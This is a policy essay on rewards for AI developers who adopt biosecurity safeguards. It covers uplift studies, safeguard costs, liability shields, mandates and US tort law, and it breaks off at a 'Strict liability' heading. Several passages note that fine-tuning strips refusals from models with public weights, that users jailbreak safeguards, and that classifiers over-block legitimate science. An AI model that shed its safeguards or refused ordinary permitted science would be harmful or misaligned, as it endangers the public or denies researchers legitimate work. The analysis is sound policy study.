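# Incentives for AI developers to adopt biosecurity safeguards: faster approvals, liability shields and shared defensive tools

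## What safeguards are wanted from AI developers in biology, and why might they not adopt them?

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent viruses, toxins and other dangerous biological agents from causing harm, whether by accident or by attack. It used to concern mainly laboratories, their materials and their staff, but it now also concerns software, because some artificial intelligence (AI) models can explain laboratory methods, troubleshoot failed experiments or propose new biological molecules. These abilities speed up work on vaccines and drugs, but they might also help someone build a biological weapon. Governments therefore want the developers of such models to adopt safeguards, meaning measures that make misuse less likely or less harmful. A government can require safeguards or reward developers that adopt them. Whether a reward is needed depends on what the safeguards cost and how much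 a developer would gain from them without it.

### General-purpose models and biological design tools

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, handle text on almost any subject. The companies that train the most capable ones, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are called frontier developers. Biological design tools are narrower models trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. A protein engineer might give such a tool a site on a target protein and get back the sequence of a new protein that should bind there.

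General-purpose models and design tools help different people. A general-purpose model can explain a procedure to a beginner and suggest why it went wrong. A design tool is most useful to someone who already knows what to ask of it and has a laboratory to test the results, since many designs fail. This division is becoming less clear, however. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, notes that general-purpose models can now operate design tools on a user's behalf, which opens the tools to people without the training. It also describes an experiment in which researchers used a biological model to generate a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people.

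### How much do the models help?

The usual measure of danger is uplift, the extra ability a model gives a user beyond what other sources, such as the internet, would give. Models do very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, according to Bengio and colleagues. But written tests don't measure how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory, and the best evidence so far suggests that in mid-2025 models helped beginners there perhaps a little.

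That evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading language models (77 people). For eight weeks they worked without instruction on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. People in the AI group did somewhat better at growing cells and tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to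 2.62.

The trial's result is consistent with no help and with a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%, and at the rates they saw, the trial was too small to have more than about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The developers' safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) were switched off, so they cannot explain the modest result. The trial ended in August 2025, before the release of any model that developers now sell.

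For those newer models, the public mostly has the developers' own word. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card says that the previous version, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". OpenAI is more tentative. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its newest model passed the warning level on three of four tests of help to novices, though two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI treats the model as high-risk in biology as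 a precaution, and says laboratory studies might change its mind.

These companies are grading their own products, mostly with tests that reveal little about what a novice can do in a lab. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed an earlier round of such tests. It found no strong evidence that the models could enable amateurs to build weapons, but considered Anthropic largely justified in tightening its precautions. That seems right. Safeguards are insurance against a harm of unknown size, and a company under pressure will be tempted to put them off.

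### The safeguards and what they cost

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of frontier developers that also helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards into five groups: limits on the knowledge a model contains, training that shapes its responses, detection of misuse, control over access, and support for defenses outside the company, such as synthesis screening (checks on orders for synthetic DNA and on the customers who place them). The list leaves out tests of what a model can do and protection of the model against theft, both of which a government would surely also ask for.

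Capability tests cost money and take time before a product has earned anything. Written tests are cheaper, but developers must keep replacing them as models improve. Trials with people are more expensive. Hong and colleagues needed a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, and had to pay every participant. A realistic study of weapons work could also breach national security rules or a treaty, so researchers use harmless substitutes. Few developers had run trials with people by July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and credits only Anthropic with such a trial, in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days on a written plan.

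A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or add classifiers to block them. All three are difficult because the same biology underlies a dangerous virus and its vaccine. Filtering can make the model worse at useful science. Classifiers slow down every answer and, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, may block many legitimate scientific questions. A virologist whose ordinary query is blocked has a reason to try another company's product. Anthropic openly accepts this tradeoff in cybersecurity, where it expects the classifiers on Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless requests.

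Vetting users reduces the problem, because a developer can relax the filters for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. But the checks require staff, put off customers who value their privacy, and exclude honest users who lack the right documents. People using stolen identities may still get through.

Monitoring is meant to catch users who spread a dangerous project over many innocent-looking questions. Developers have to analyze patterns of use over time, which reduces users' privacy and takes computing power. OpenAI now monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra that involves outside tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". That system looks for misbehavior by the model itself, but there is no evident reason why monitoring for biological misuse on the same scale would be cheap. Somebody also has to act on the results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a paper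 on layered safeguards, notes that logs are only as useful as the process for examining them.

These safeguards matter little if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without a classifier or monitor, and can undo its refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training. Researchers have already removed refusals this way from models whose weights are public. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on the companies' safety claims, argues that once a developer admits its model may be dangerous, it has to stop both misuse through its own service and theft of the weights. Protecting the weights with encryption and tight access controls costs money and slows down the developer's own researchers.

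The bluntest safeguard is to delay a model's release or limit access to vetted users. A developer that does this loses sales and market position. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company paused a large training run until new safety and security requirements were in place, then restarted it on August 28, 2026. Worries about cyberattacks drove that pause, but idle hardware would cost just as much during a pause over biological risks.

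The Frontier Model Forum gives no cost figures for the safeguards on its list. A government that wanted to offset those costs would have to rely on the developers' own estimates.

### Why private interest falls short

A developer pays these costs itself, but if its model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the harm falls on people who never bought anything from the company and had no say in its decisions. Economists call this an externality, and the textbook conclusion is that a company that counts only its own losses will spend less on prevention than the public would want. Even a company that wants to prevent an attack may stop at the point where the next safeguard costs it more than it expects to save.

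Competition makes the shortfall worse. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, tested how often various models refuse dangerous biological questions. The least cautious model refused fewer than 10% and the most cautious nearly all. The best of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, refused less than half. SecureBio also estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones. If that is right, a careful firm that spends heavily on safeguards delays public access to a given capability by only a few months, and meanwhile risks losing impatient customers to a rival. The Frontier Model Forum grants that safeguards on one company's model may become obsolete once others release similar models without them. Its members have an interest in saying so, but SecureBio's figures support the claim. They also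 suggest that a reward that appeals only to firms that are already careful would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Still, developers have adopted more safeguards than the textbook story predicts, which is almost none. Of the frontier language models that Epoch AI catalogued, 95% have some documented safeguard. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them under no legal duty to do so. Three pressures probably explain this. A company whose product was involved in a biological attack would badly damage its reputation. The attack might also lead to harsher regulation of the whole industry, and some regulation has already arrived. Anthropic, for example, now has a compliance framework for a California statute on frontier AI and for the European Union's code of practice. Finally, companies need skilled researchers, who are scarce,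 and some of them care a great deal about catastrophic risk.

It is harder to say how reliable these pressures are. Reputation depends on what outsiders can see, and they can see that a company has a classifier much more easily than whether it works. The spread in SecureBio's results is what one would expect if many developers had safeguards but only some had good ones. The pressures also mostly affect famous companies with a lot to lose, and have little effect on a small group that posts a model online and moves on.

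### Biological design tools are a different case

Few biological design tools have safeguards. One survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found them in only 3% of 375 tools. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* reports a similar share for more than 360 models, though the most capable tended to have more protection. The largest count, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. About 3.2% of them had a documented safeguard, or 1.4% excluding frontier language models.

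These numbers overstate the problem. Many of the tools do nothing that would interest an attacker, so their lack of safeguards matters little. Epoch AI also used software to read most of the papers and checked by hand the entries where the software reported a safeguard, so any remaining errors are probably safeguards the software missed. A more worrying finding comes from another study that Bengio and colleagues cite, which judged 23% of the highest-performing tools to have high potential for misuse and found that 61.5% of those were fully open source.

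Universities make most of these tools. Unlike OpenAI, a university laboratory usually sells nothing, so it has no customers to lose and no revenue to gain from an earlier launch. It wants publications, grants, computing time and colleagues who use its work, and openness helps it get all of these. It also can't easily copy a frontier developer's safeguards. Classifiers, monitoring and user vetting require people to use the model through a service that the developer runs, and Epoch AI found that only 3.8% of the models were available solely through such an interface. A laboratory that wanted one would have to pay for it out of a research grant. A less expensive option is to leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, as the makers of the genome model Evo 2 did, but if the weights are public, a user can train the missing ability back in.

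Money for secure hosting, or credit from funders and journals, would therefore motivate an academic group more than protection from lawsuits it does not expect. Rewarding the developers of a few base models could affect many downstream tools, because about a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's database are adaptations of an existing model, and 58 of them build on a single family, ESM-2.

Governments and their advisers have mostly looked at three rewards for frontier developers, each of which can be made conditional on the developer continuing to meet stated safeguards. Expedited approval is a faster official decision on a product, permit or release. A liability shield reduces what a court can make a developer pay if its model contributes to harm. Shared defensive tools, such as common test sets or software for screening DNA orders, are resources that a developer would otherwise have to build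 alone or do without.

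## When does a reward change what a developer does?

A reward changes what a developer does only if the developer would otherwise have rejected the safeguard and the reward is large enough to reverse that decision. The arithmetic below uses illustrative figures, because nobody knows the true chance of a biological attack or what a court would do after one. It still shows which figures determine whether a reward changes the decision.

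### A worked example

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer C a year and cuts the yearly chance of an attack involving its AI model from p0 to p1. If an attack happens, q is the chance that a court makes the developer pay, and W is the most it can pay. The developer expects to lose p0qW a year to lawsuits without the safeguard and p1qW with it. So a developer that cares only about money adopts the safeguard if C is below (p0 − p1)qW.

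Now suppose the government grants full immunity to any developer that adopts the safeguard. Adoption then removes the whole expected loss, so the developer adopts if C is below p0qW.

Suppose p0 is 1%, p1 is 0.6%, q is 0.3 and W is $50 billion. The developer will spend up to $60 million a year on the safeguard without immunity, and up to $150 million with it. If the safeguard costs $100 million a year, the developer will adopt it only with immunity.

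If an attack would do $500 billion of damage, the safeguard prevents an expected $2 billion of harm a year. The developer ignores most of this public benefit because it expects to pay only 3% of the damage from any attack. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives two reasons why liability falls short in this way: victims may never sue, and the firm may be unable to pay in full. Economists call a firm that can't pay judgment-proof.

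### The next safeguard

The shield can also remove a developer's financial incentive to add further safeguards. Suppose another safeguard costs $10 million and cuts the chance of an attack from 0.6% to 0.5%, which is worth $500 million a year to society. A developer that victims can still sue would buy it, because the lower risk is worth $15 million to that developer. An immune developer would not, because it already has its reward and would gain nothing by spending the $10 million.

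A developer that is immune from liability still has a reputation to protect. But for reputation alone to justify the second safeguard, the developer would have to expect an attack to cost it more than $10 billion in lost business. The largest companies might expect that, but many smaller ones don't have $10 billion of business to lose.

A shield can even leave the public worse off than no policy. If the first safeguard cost $50 million instead of $100 million, a developer without immunity would adopt both safeguards, reducing the chance of an attack to 0.5%. With the shield, it would adopt only the first, and the chance would be 0.6%.

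Officials could fix this by making immunity conditional on both safeguards, which together cost $110 million in the original example, still less than the $150 million that immunity is worth. But they can only require the second safeguard if they know about it, and in a field that moves this fast, it may not exist when they write the conditions. Shavell's 1983 paper treats regulators' ignorance of risks as the main weakness of regulation, and conditional immunity has the same weakness.

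Another option is a weaker shield, under which adoption reduces q from 0.3 to, say, 0.1 instead of zero. The developer will then pay up to $120 million for the first safeguard, so it still adopts that one. The second safeguard is now worth $5 million to the developer instead of nothing, still too little for it to adopt. A weaker shield also attracts fewer developers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes immunity from lawsuits over users' misuse for developers that obtain a private certificate. Ball concedes that some might not join if the law merely presumed certified developers to be careful.

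### Would good courts make the shield unnecessary?

The example assumes that a court might make a developer pay whether or not it had adopted the safeguard. Under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it was careless, a court that made no mistakes would not do that. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) describes a restaurant that can install sprinklers for $2,000 to cut the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Without sprinklers, it expects to pay $4,000 in damages. If it installs them, it pays only the $2,000, even if there is a fire, because the court finds that it took proper care.

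In such a world, the developer would adopt the $100 million safeguard without any shield, since taking care would already spare it $150 million in expected liability. It would buy the second safeguard too, because a court would consider it careless to omit such a cheap and useful measure. Immunity would add no incentive to adopt either safeguard, and it would remove the reason to keep improving.

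The case for a liability shield depends on courts making mistakes. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage firms from socially valuable activities, and that safety standards can help by reducing the risk. They find that a firm that meets the standards should be free of liability in some situations and face only smaller penalties in others. Shavell opposes immunity for firms that comply with regulation, because it is seldom economical for a regulator to examine a firm's conduct in as much detail as a court does after an accident.

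Both arguments have some merit here. Courts have no established checklist of biosecurity measures for AI, so a careful developer could reasonably fear being found liable. But regulators don't have a complete checklist either, and full immunity would protect developers who followed the regulators' list even if it left out important measures.

Other rewards avoid this problem. Suppose a developer that adopts the first safeguard receives a benefit worth B a year, such as a faster permit, and victims can still sue it. The developer will adopt the safeguard if C is below $60 million plus B, so a benefit of just over $40 million is enough for the $100 million safeguard. It also still buys the second safeguard, which is still worth $15 million to it. A shared tool can work by reducing C. If free test sets and screening software brought the cost of the first safeguard down to $50 million, the developer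 would adopt it with no other reward.

### Four tests for a reward

The example suggests four tests for any reward. Is it worth more to the developer than the safeguard costs? Can the government withhold it from developers that refuse the safeguard? Would developers adopt the safeguard without it? And would the riskiest developers accept it?

Developers have published little about what safeguards cost, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave one figure in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that the classifiers that block bioweapon-related answers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of the company's models. At that rate, a developer that spent $2 billion a year running its models would pay about $100 million for classifiers, as in the example.

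Whether immunity is worth that much depends heavily on q. If a developer puts the chance of having to pay at 3% instead of 30%, immunity is worth $15 million to it, too little to justify the $100 million safeguard. A small company with only $100 million to lose would value immunity at $300,000 a year even if q were 0.3. A liability shield therefore attracts only firms that fear being sued and have a lot to lose.

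To influence a developer, the reward must also end if the developer drops the safeguard. A legislature can write a liability shield this way, as Ball proposes. Under his proposal, the certifier can revoke a developer's protection, and the government can revoke a lax certifier's license, which ends protection for all its clients at once. Ball intends this second power to keep developers away from lenient certifiers. But the government would find it hard to use if half the industry had the same certifier, because careful companies would lose their protection too.

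Shared defensive tools are harder to use as a reward for adopting safeguards. If a tool makes AI models safer, withholding it from a careless developer also puts the public at risk. It is probably better to give such tools to all developers and accept that they work as a subsidy.

Epoch AI found that most frontier language models already have some documented safeguard, so there is a real risk of rewarding developers for what they already do. A liability shield for any developer with a classifier, for example, would go to Anthropic for something it has done unrewarded since mid-2025. Such a reward might still keep existing safeguards in place. Amodei points out that nothing requires companies to keep their classifiers, and worries that they will start removing them to save money. But the public would benefit more if the conditions went beyond current practice, and they would have to become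 stricter as practice improved.

The riskiest developers are the hardest to attract with a liability shield. If two firms are equally rich and equally likely to have to pay damages, the one with the more dangerous product should value immunity more. But firms also differ in wealth and in how likely they are to have to pay. An anonymous group that posts a powerful model online may be both the most dangerous developer and the least worried about a lawsuit. A foreign company may be out of reach of the courts. The shield would then go mainly to rich, visible companies, many of which are already fairly careful.

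### Mandates and purchasing conditions

A mandate can affect the developer's decision just as a reward does. In the example, a fine of just over $40 million for going without the first safeguard would have the same effect as a benefit of that size, if the fine were certain to be imposed. If inspectors caught only one offender in four, the fine would have to exceed $160 million. Unlike a reward, a mandate also applies to developers that would never volunteer, and it leaves them to bear the cost of the safeguard without receiving anything from the public in return.

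A mandate can also take effect before an attack happens. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* identifies four considerations in choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run. For biological attacks, the considerations about paying and being sued clearly favor regulation. Knowledge favors liability, since developers know more about their own systems than officials do.

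Running costs usually favor liability as well, because courts examine only the firms whose activities have led to harm. In Shavell's restaurant example, inspecting each kitchen costs $500, while the expected cost of a court's inquiry is $5. This difference matters much less for frontier AI, where a regulator would have only a handful of companies to inspect. Ball notes that their small number makes them relatively easy for the law to oversee. He still prefers a voluntary scheme, mainly because he thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and competing certifiers would find better methods. Those are good reasons to let private bodies do the testing, but a government could still require developers to hire one.

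Purchasing conditions fall between a reward and a mandate. A government can refuse to buy AI services from any developer that lacks certain safeguards. A developer that has them gains a benefit B equal to its profit on government sales, and the arrangement doesn't weaken liability. The government can easily withhold the benefit, and it can often write the conditions into its contracts without a new law.

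However, purchasing conditions affect only companies that want the government's business. In the example, a developer that made $30 million a year from government contracts would give them up rather than pay for the $100 million safeguard. A developer could also sell the government a well-protected version and leave its public product unchanged. An attacker would use the public product, so the conditions would have to cover everything the company sells. Academic developers sell nothing to the government, but many rely on public grants, to which a funding agency could attach similar conditions.

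### Why reward companies that are asking for rules?

In 2026 two leading developers began asking for binding rules, which seems to make rewards unnecessary. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a system modeled on aviation safety in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Independent experts would have to test the largest AI models for four kinds of danger, including help with biological weapons, and the government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

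These requests make sense even for a company that won't adopt every safeguard on its own, because a rule that also binds its rivals would keep them from winning customers by being less careful. Amodei fears that without government action companies may end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by dropping its safeguards but all are worse off if everyone does. If he is right, these companies should accept a mandate without a reward, and offering them immunity would be a waste.

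There are less flattering explanations. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observes that a well-resourced frontier developer already does everything on OpenAI's list. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. But Lehane wants the rules to apply only to the few companies with the most capable systems, exempting startups and researchers far from the frontier. Such rules would put little burden on small competitors, though they would also do little to control the models those competitors release.

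A company that supports rules in general may still oppose a particular bill. In an earlier letter to California's governor, OpenAI asked the state to align its rules with national and global standards, and warned that a patchwork of state laws would hold the industry back. Lehane now supports state laws until Congress acts, and says OpenAI now supports some bills it had not endorsed before. The company might change its position again if a strict bill came close to passing.

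The better argument for rewards is that they could be useful before a requested mandate becomes law. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported in September that Congress had yet to pass a federal framework for AI. States have moved faster. The Illinois legislature has passed a law requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditing. Amodei himself warns that Congress can take years to act, and that AI may change enormously in that time.

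This argument is weaker for a liability shield than for other rewards, because a shield also needs a new law. A shield would be quicker than a mandate only if it were much easier to pass, and the developers' support for mandates makes that less likely. It could also delay the mandate, since companies that already had immunity would have less to gain from a new bargain. A legislature that wanted a temporary shield could set an end date from the start. Purchasing conditions and shared tools are better interim measures, because governments can often introduce them under existing powers.

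Rewards may also be useful where a mandate would be hard to enforce. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) explains that these tools are difficult to regulate because many small laboratories around the world make them. A regulator would struggle to track them all, and developers could move to countries with looser rules. Limits based on computing power don't help much either, since RoseTTAFold, a popular tool for predicting protein structures, cost only about $10,000 to train at 2023 prices. For academic laboratories, the useful rewards are those that lower C, such as secure hosting, rather than immunity.

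A mandate can also target a later step, when someone turns a design into physical DNA. Lehane supports a California bill, AB 1864, that would require companies that make synthetic genes or gene-synthesis machines to follow federal screening standards. Such a rule applies to an order whether the customer designed the sequence with a commercial AI model, a free academic tool or no AI at all.

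## What could a developer be sued for if its model helped in a biological attack?

A liability shield is worth only as much as the liability it removes. In the worked example, that value depended largely on q, the chance that a court would make the developer pay after an attack. No American court appears to have ruled on a biological attack involving an AI model, so any estimate of q must draw on general law and on lawsuits over other harms, especially shootings.

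The relevant law is mostly tort law, which is made largely by state courts and lets injured people claim damages from whoever wronged them. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a primer from the research organization RAND, examines how it applies to developers whose models cause large-scale harm or help someone else cause it. *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025), a submission to the White House from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, cites the primer for three possible grounds for a suit: negligence, product liability and public nuisance.

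### Negligence

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable injury to others. A victim must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

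People who caught the disease could easily show a duty and an injury, because negligence law protects strangers as well as customers from physical harm. Businesses would find it much harder because, as Ramakrishnan notes, the duty to avoid causing purely economic loss exists only in narrow circumstances. A restaurant that lost a year's income to a lockdown would probably get nothing. Lost income could be a large part of an epidemic's cost, so a developer might owe much less than the damage it helped cause, even if it lost in court and could pay in full.

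Breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have done about the risks it could foresee. Frontier developers publish assessments of how much their models might help an attacker, so they could hardly claim that they foresaw no risk. They would argue that they took proper care. An essay in Noema contends that a developer that did the standard testing and safety training is unlikely to be liable if someone then gets around the model's safeguards, or "jailbreaks" it, even if the engineers knew that those safeguards would probably fail.

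### Industry practice as evidence

That may be too generous to developers. Courts look at what others in an industry do, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards therefore already have legal force. A developer that skips a test its competitors run gives the victims' lawyers an obvious argument. But following the industry isn't a complete defense. The paper describes a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court could reason the same way about a cheap biosecurity safeguard that no developer had adopted.

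A developer's promises may also be used against it. California now requires frontier developers to have safety frameworks, and lawyers could compare what a company did with what it promised in its framework.

Hopkins and colleagues worry about what this means for small developers. They point out that the leading firms' published reports show a common set of biological tests, which are expensive to run. If those tests become the measure of reasonable care, a start-up or university that can't afford them could be liable when someone uses its model to build a weapon. The worry is reasonable but easy to exaggerate, because the care a court expects depends on the risk. The maker of a weak model shouldn't have to test it as thoroughly as OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra. But if a small company releases a model as capable as the leaders', being short of money doesn't usually excuse it from taking the same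 care, and it is hard to see why it should.

The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage testing, because a developer that discovers its model could help a novice carry out an attack has created evidence that it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because the public relies heavily on developers to find and disclose such risks.

### The attacker's own crime

A careless developer would still argue that the attacker caused the deaths. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as an intervening cause, which relieves people of liability for earlier carelessness that made the crime easier. They make exceptions when the risk of that crime was the reason care was required. For example, a landlord who leaves a building's front door broken may be liable to a tenant whom an intruder attacks. Biosecurity safeguards exist to stop criminals, so a developer that left them out would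 have trouble arguing that a criminal attack was unforeseeable. Kierans and colleagues draw a similar lesson from nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they fail to provide adequate security.

OpenAI is now testing these arguments in Florida, where two people died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one victim sued the company in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT gave the accused gunman tactical advice and that his conversations with it would have alerted "any thinking human" to his plans (EIN Presswire, *Lawsuit*, 2026). In one of the suits over the shooting, OpenAI has replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, 2026).

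That reply is harder to make about the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the shooting say that the company's automated systems flagged the suspect's account for planning gun violence eight months before it, and that its investigators recommended telling the police. OpenAI closed the account, but she opened another, which the company says it didn't know about until after the shooting. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account of its internal decisions and wants the cases heard in British Columbia. The province has also sued OpenAI in California for negligence and for designing an unsafe product. It wants the company to pay for a new school, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

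If a developer's monitoring flagged a user for suspicious questions about a dangerous virus and nobody acted, a lawsuit over the resulting attack would resemble the Tumbler Ridge case. If the attacker had instead spread innocent-looking questions over many accounts, the developer could say it had no way of knowing, and the victims would have to argue that its safeguards in general were too weak.

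### Proof that the model mattered

A victim must also show that, more likely than not, the attack would not have succeeded without the developer's carelessness. If the carelessness multiplied an attacker's chance of success by k, the chance that it was responsible for any one success is about 1 − 1/k, which is more than half only if k is above 2.

At a k of 1.4, the estimate from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the chance that AI was responsible for a given success is 29%, and a victim would lose on that evidence alone. At 2.62, the top of the trial's plausible range, the chance is 62% and the victim could win.

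Courts would consider more than averages. Saved conversations might show the model solving a problem that the attacker had been stuck on for months, which would be far stronger evidence. Models have also improved since the trial, and small gains on many steps could add up to a large one.

However, the trial compared AI with no AI, while a victim has to compare the careless developer's model with a properly safeguarded one. If a safeguarded model would have answered the same questions, or the attacker would have switched to an equally capable open-weight model, the missing safeguard made no difference. An attacker who ran a downloaded model at home may also have left no record of the conversations.

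OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave the accused Florida gunman only publicly available facts. Much of virology is public too, so a developer would surely make the same argument after a biological attack. The argument would be least convincing in the cases Hopkins and colleagues single out, where a model gives step-by-step directions, conveys practical laboratory knowledge that is otherwise hard to learn, or generates something new.

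### Is a chatbot's answer a product?

Product liability concerns injuries from defective products. *Insuring emerging risks* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) describes it as strict, meaning that a commercial seller can be liable however careful it was. Ramakrishnan says that only some of the doctrine is strict. Product liability could still spare victims much of the work of proving what a developer's staff knew and did.

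Plaintiffs would first have to show that the model was a product. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, according to Ramakrishnan. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas it expressed. By January 2026 the defendants had agreed to settle the case.

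The distinction between an app and its ideas could decide a biological case, because courts have long been reluctant to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two mushroom pickers who became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia, holding that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book. OpenAI similarly argues in Florida that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It also invokes the constitutional protection of free speech, a defense the widow has asked the court to reject, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

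Victims of a biological attack would answer that they were suing over a missing classifier, which is part of the design, and not over the virology itself. They would still need to show that the design was defective. A model that explains virology accurately works as its maker intended, so their best evidence would be a competitor's model that blocked the same requests while remaining useful to scientists.

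Product liability would also not apply to some important developers. Ramakrishnan points out that it would not cover harm from stolen weights or from many open-source releases, because nobody sold the model to the person who misused it. It probably would not apply to a university laboratory that gives away a biological design tool, although victims could still sue the laboratory for negligence.

Software companies have mostly escaped both kinds of suit so far. Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* attributes this partly to the difficulty of saying what care a software developer owes, and partly to contracts in which customers accept the software as it is. Those contracts would do little to protect a developer after an epidemic, since most of the victims would not have signed one.

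### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public health. Governments often sue over public nuisances and can ask a court to make the defendant stop or pay to repair the damage. A state that had spent billions containing an epidemic might use nuisance law to recover costs that it could not recover through a negligence claim.

In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to halt development of the most advanced models. They accuse the companies of business practices that create a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, alleges in its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), that the companies' systems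 spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. But the incidents at the start of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) all involve AI agents acting without human control, mostly by breaking into computer systems.

The nonprofits' suit probably has little chance of success. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in the same month, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over social media's effect on children. But a shield against damages would not protect a developer from a court order to stop work. The nonprofits are seeking a court order rather than damages, and eight states that sued OpenAI in October are partly seeking one too.

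### Does Section 230 already protect developers?

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service cannot "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. This is the main reason people can't sue a social network over most of what its users post. In September 2026 a federal judge relied on Section 230 to dismiss, for now, a suit over fraudulent apps in Google's store, as Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports.

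Other people had made those apps, but a chatbot's answer is composed by the developer's own model. Hopkins and colleagues cite Justice Neil Gorsuch, who discussed this point at the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that such material is not protected.

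Hopkins and colleagues call these remarks dicta, meaning comments in a judge's opinion that don't bind later courts. They carry even less weight than dicta, because Gorsuch was restating one side's argument in a question to its lawyer, and asked the lawyer to assume that it was right. The Court then resolved the case without deciding what Section 230 covers. Still, his reading fits the words of the law, and a developer would be unwise to count on Section 230 for protection. A website that only hosts a model someone else uploaded would have a better claim to it.

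### Strict liability

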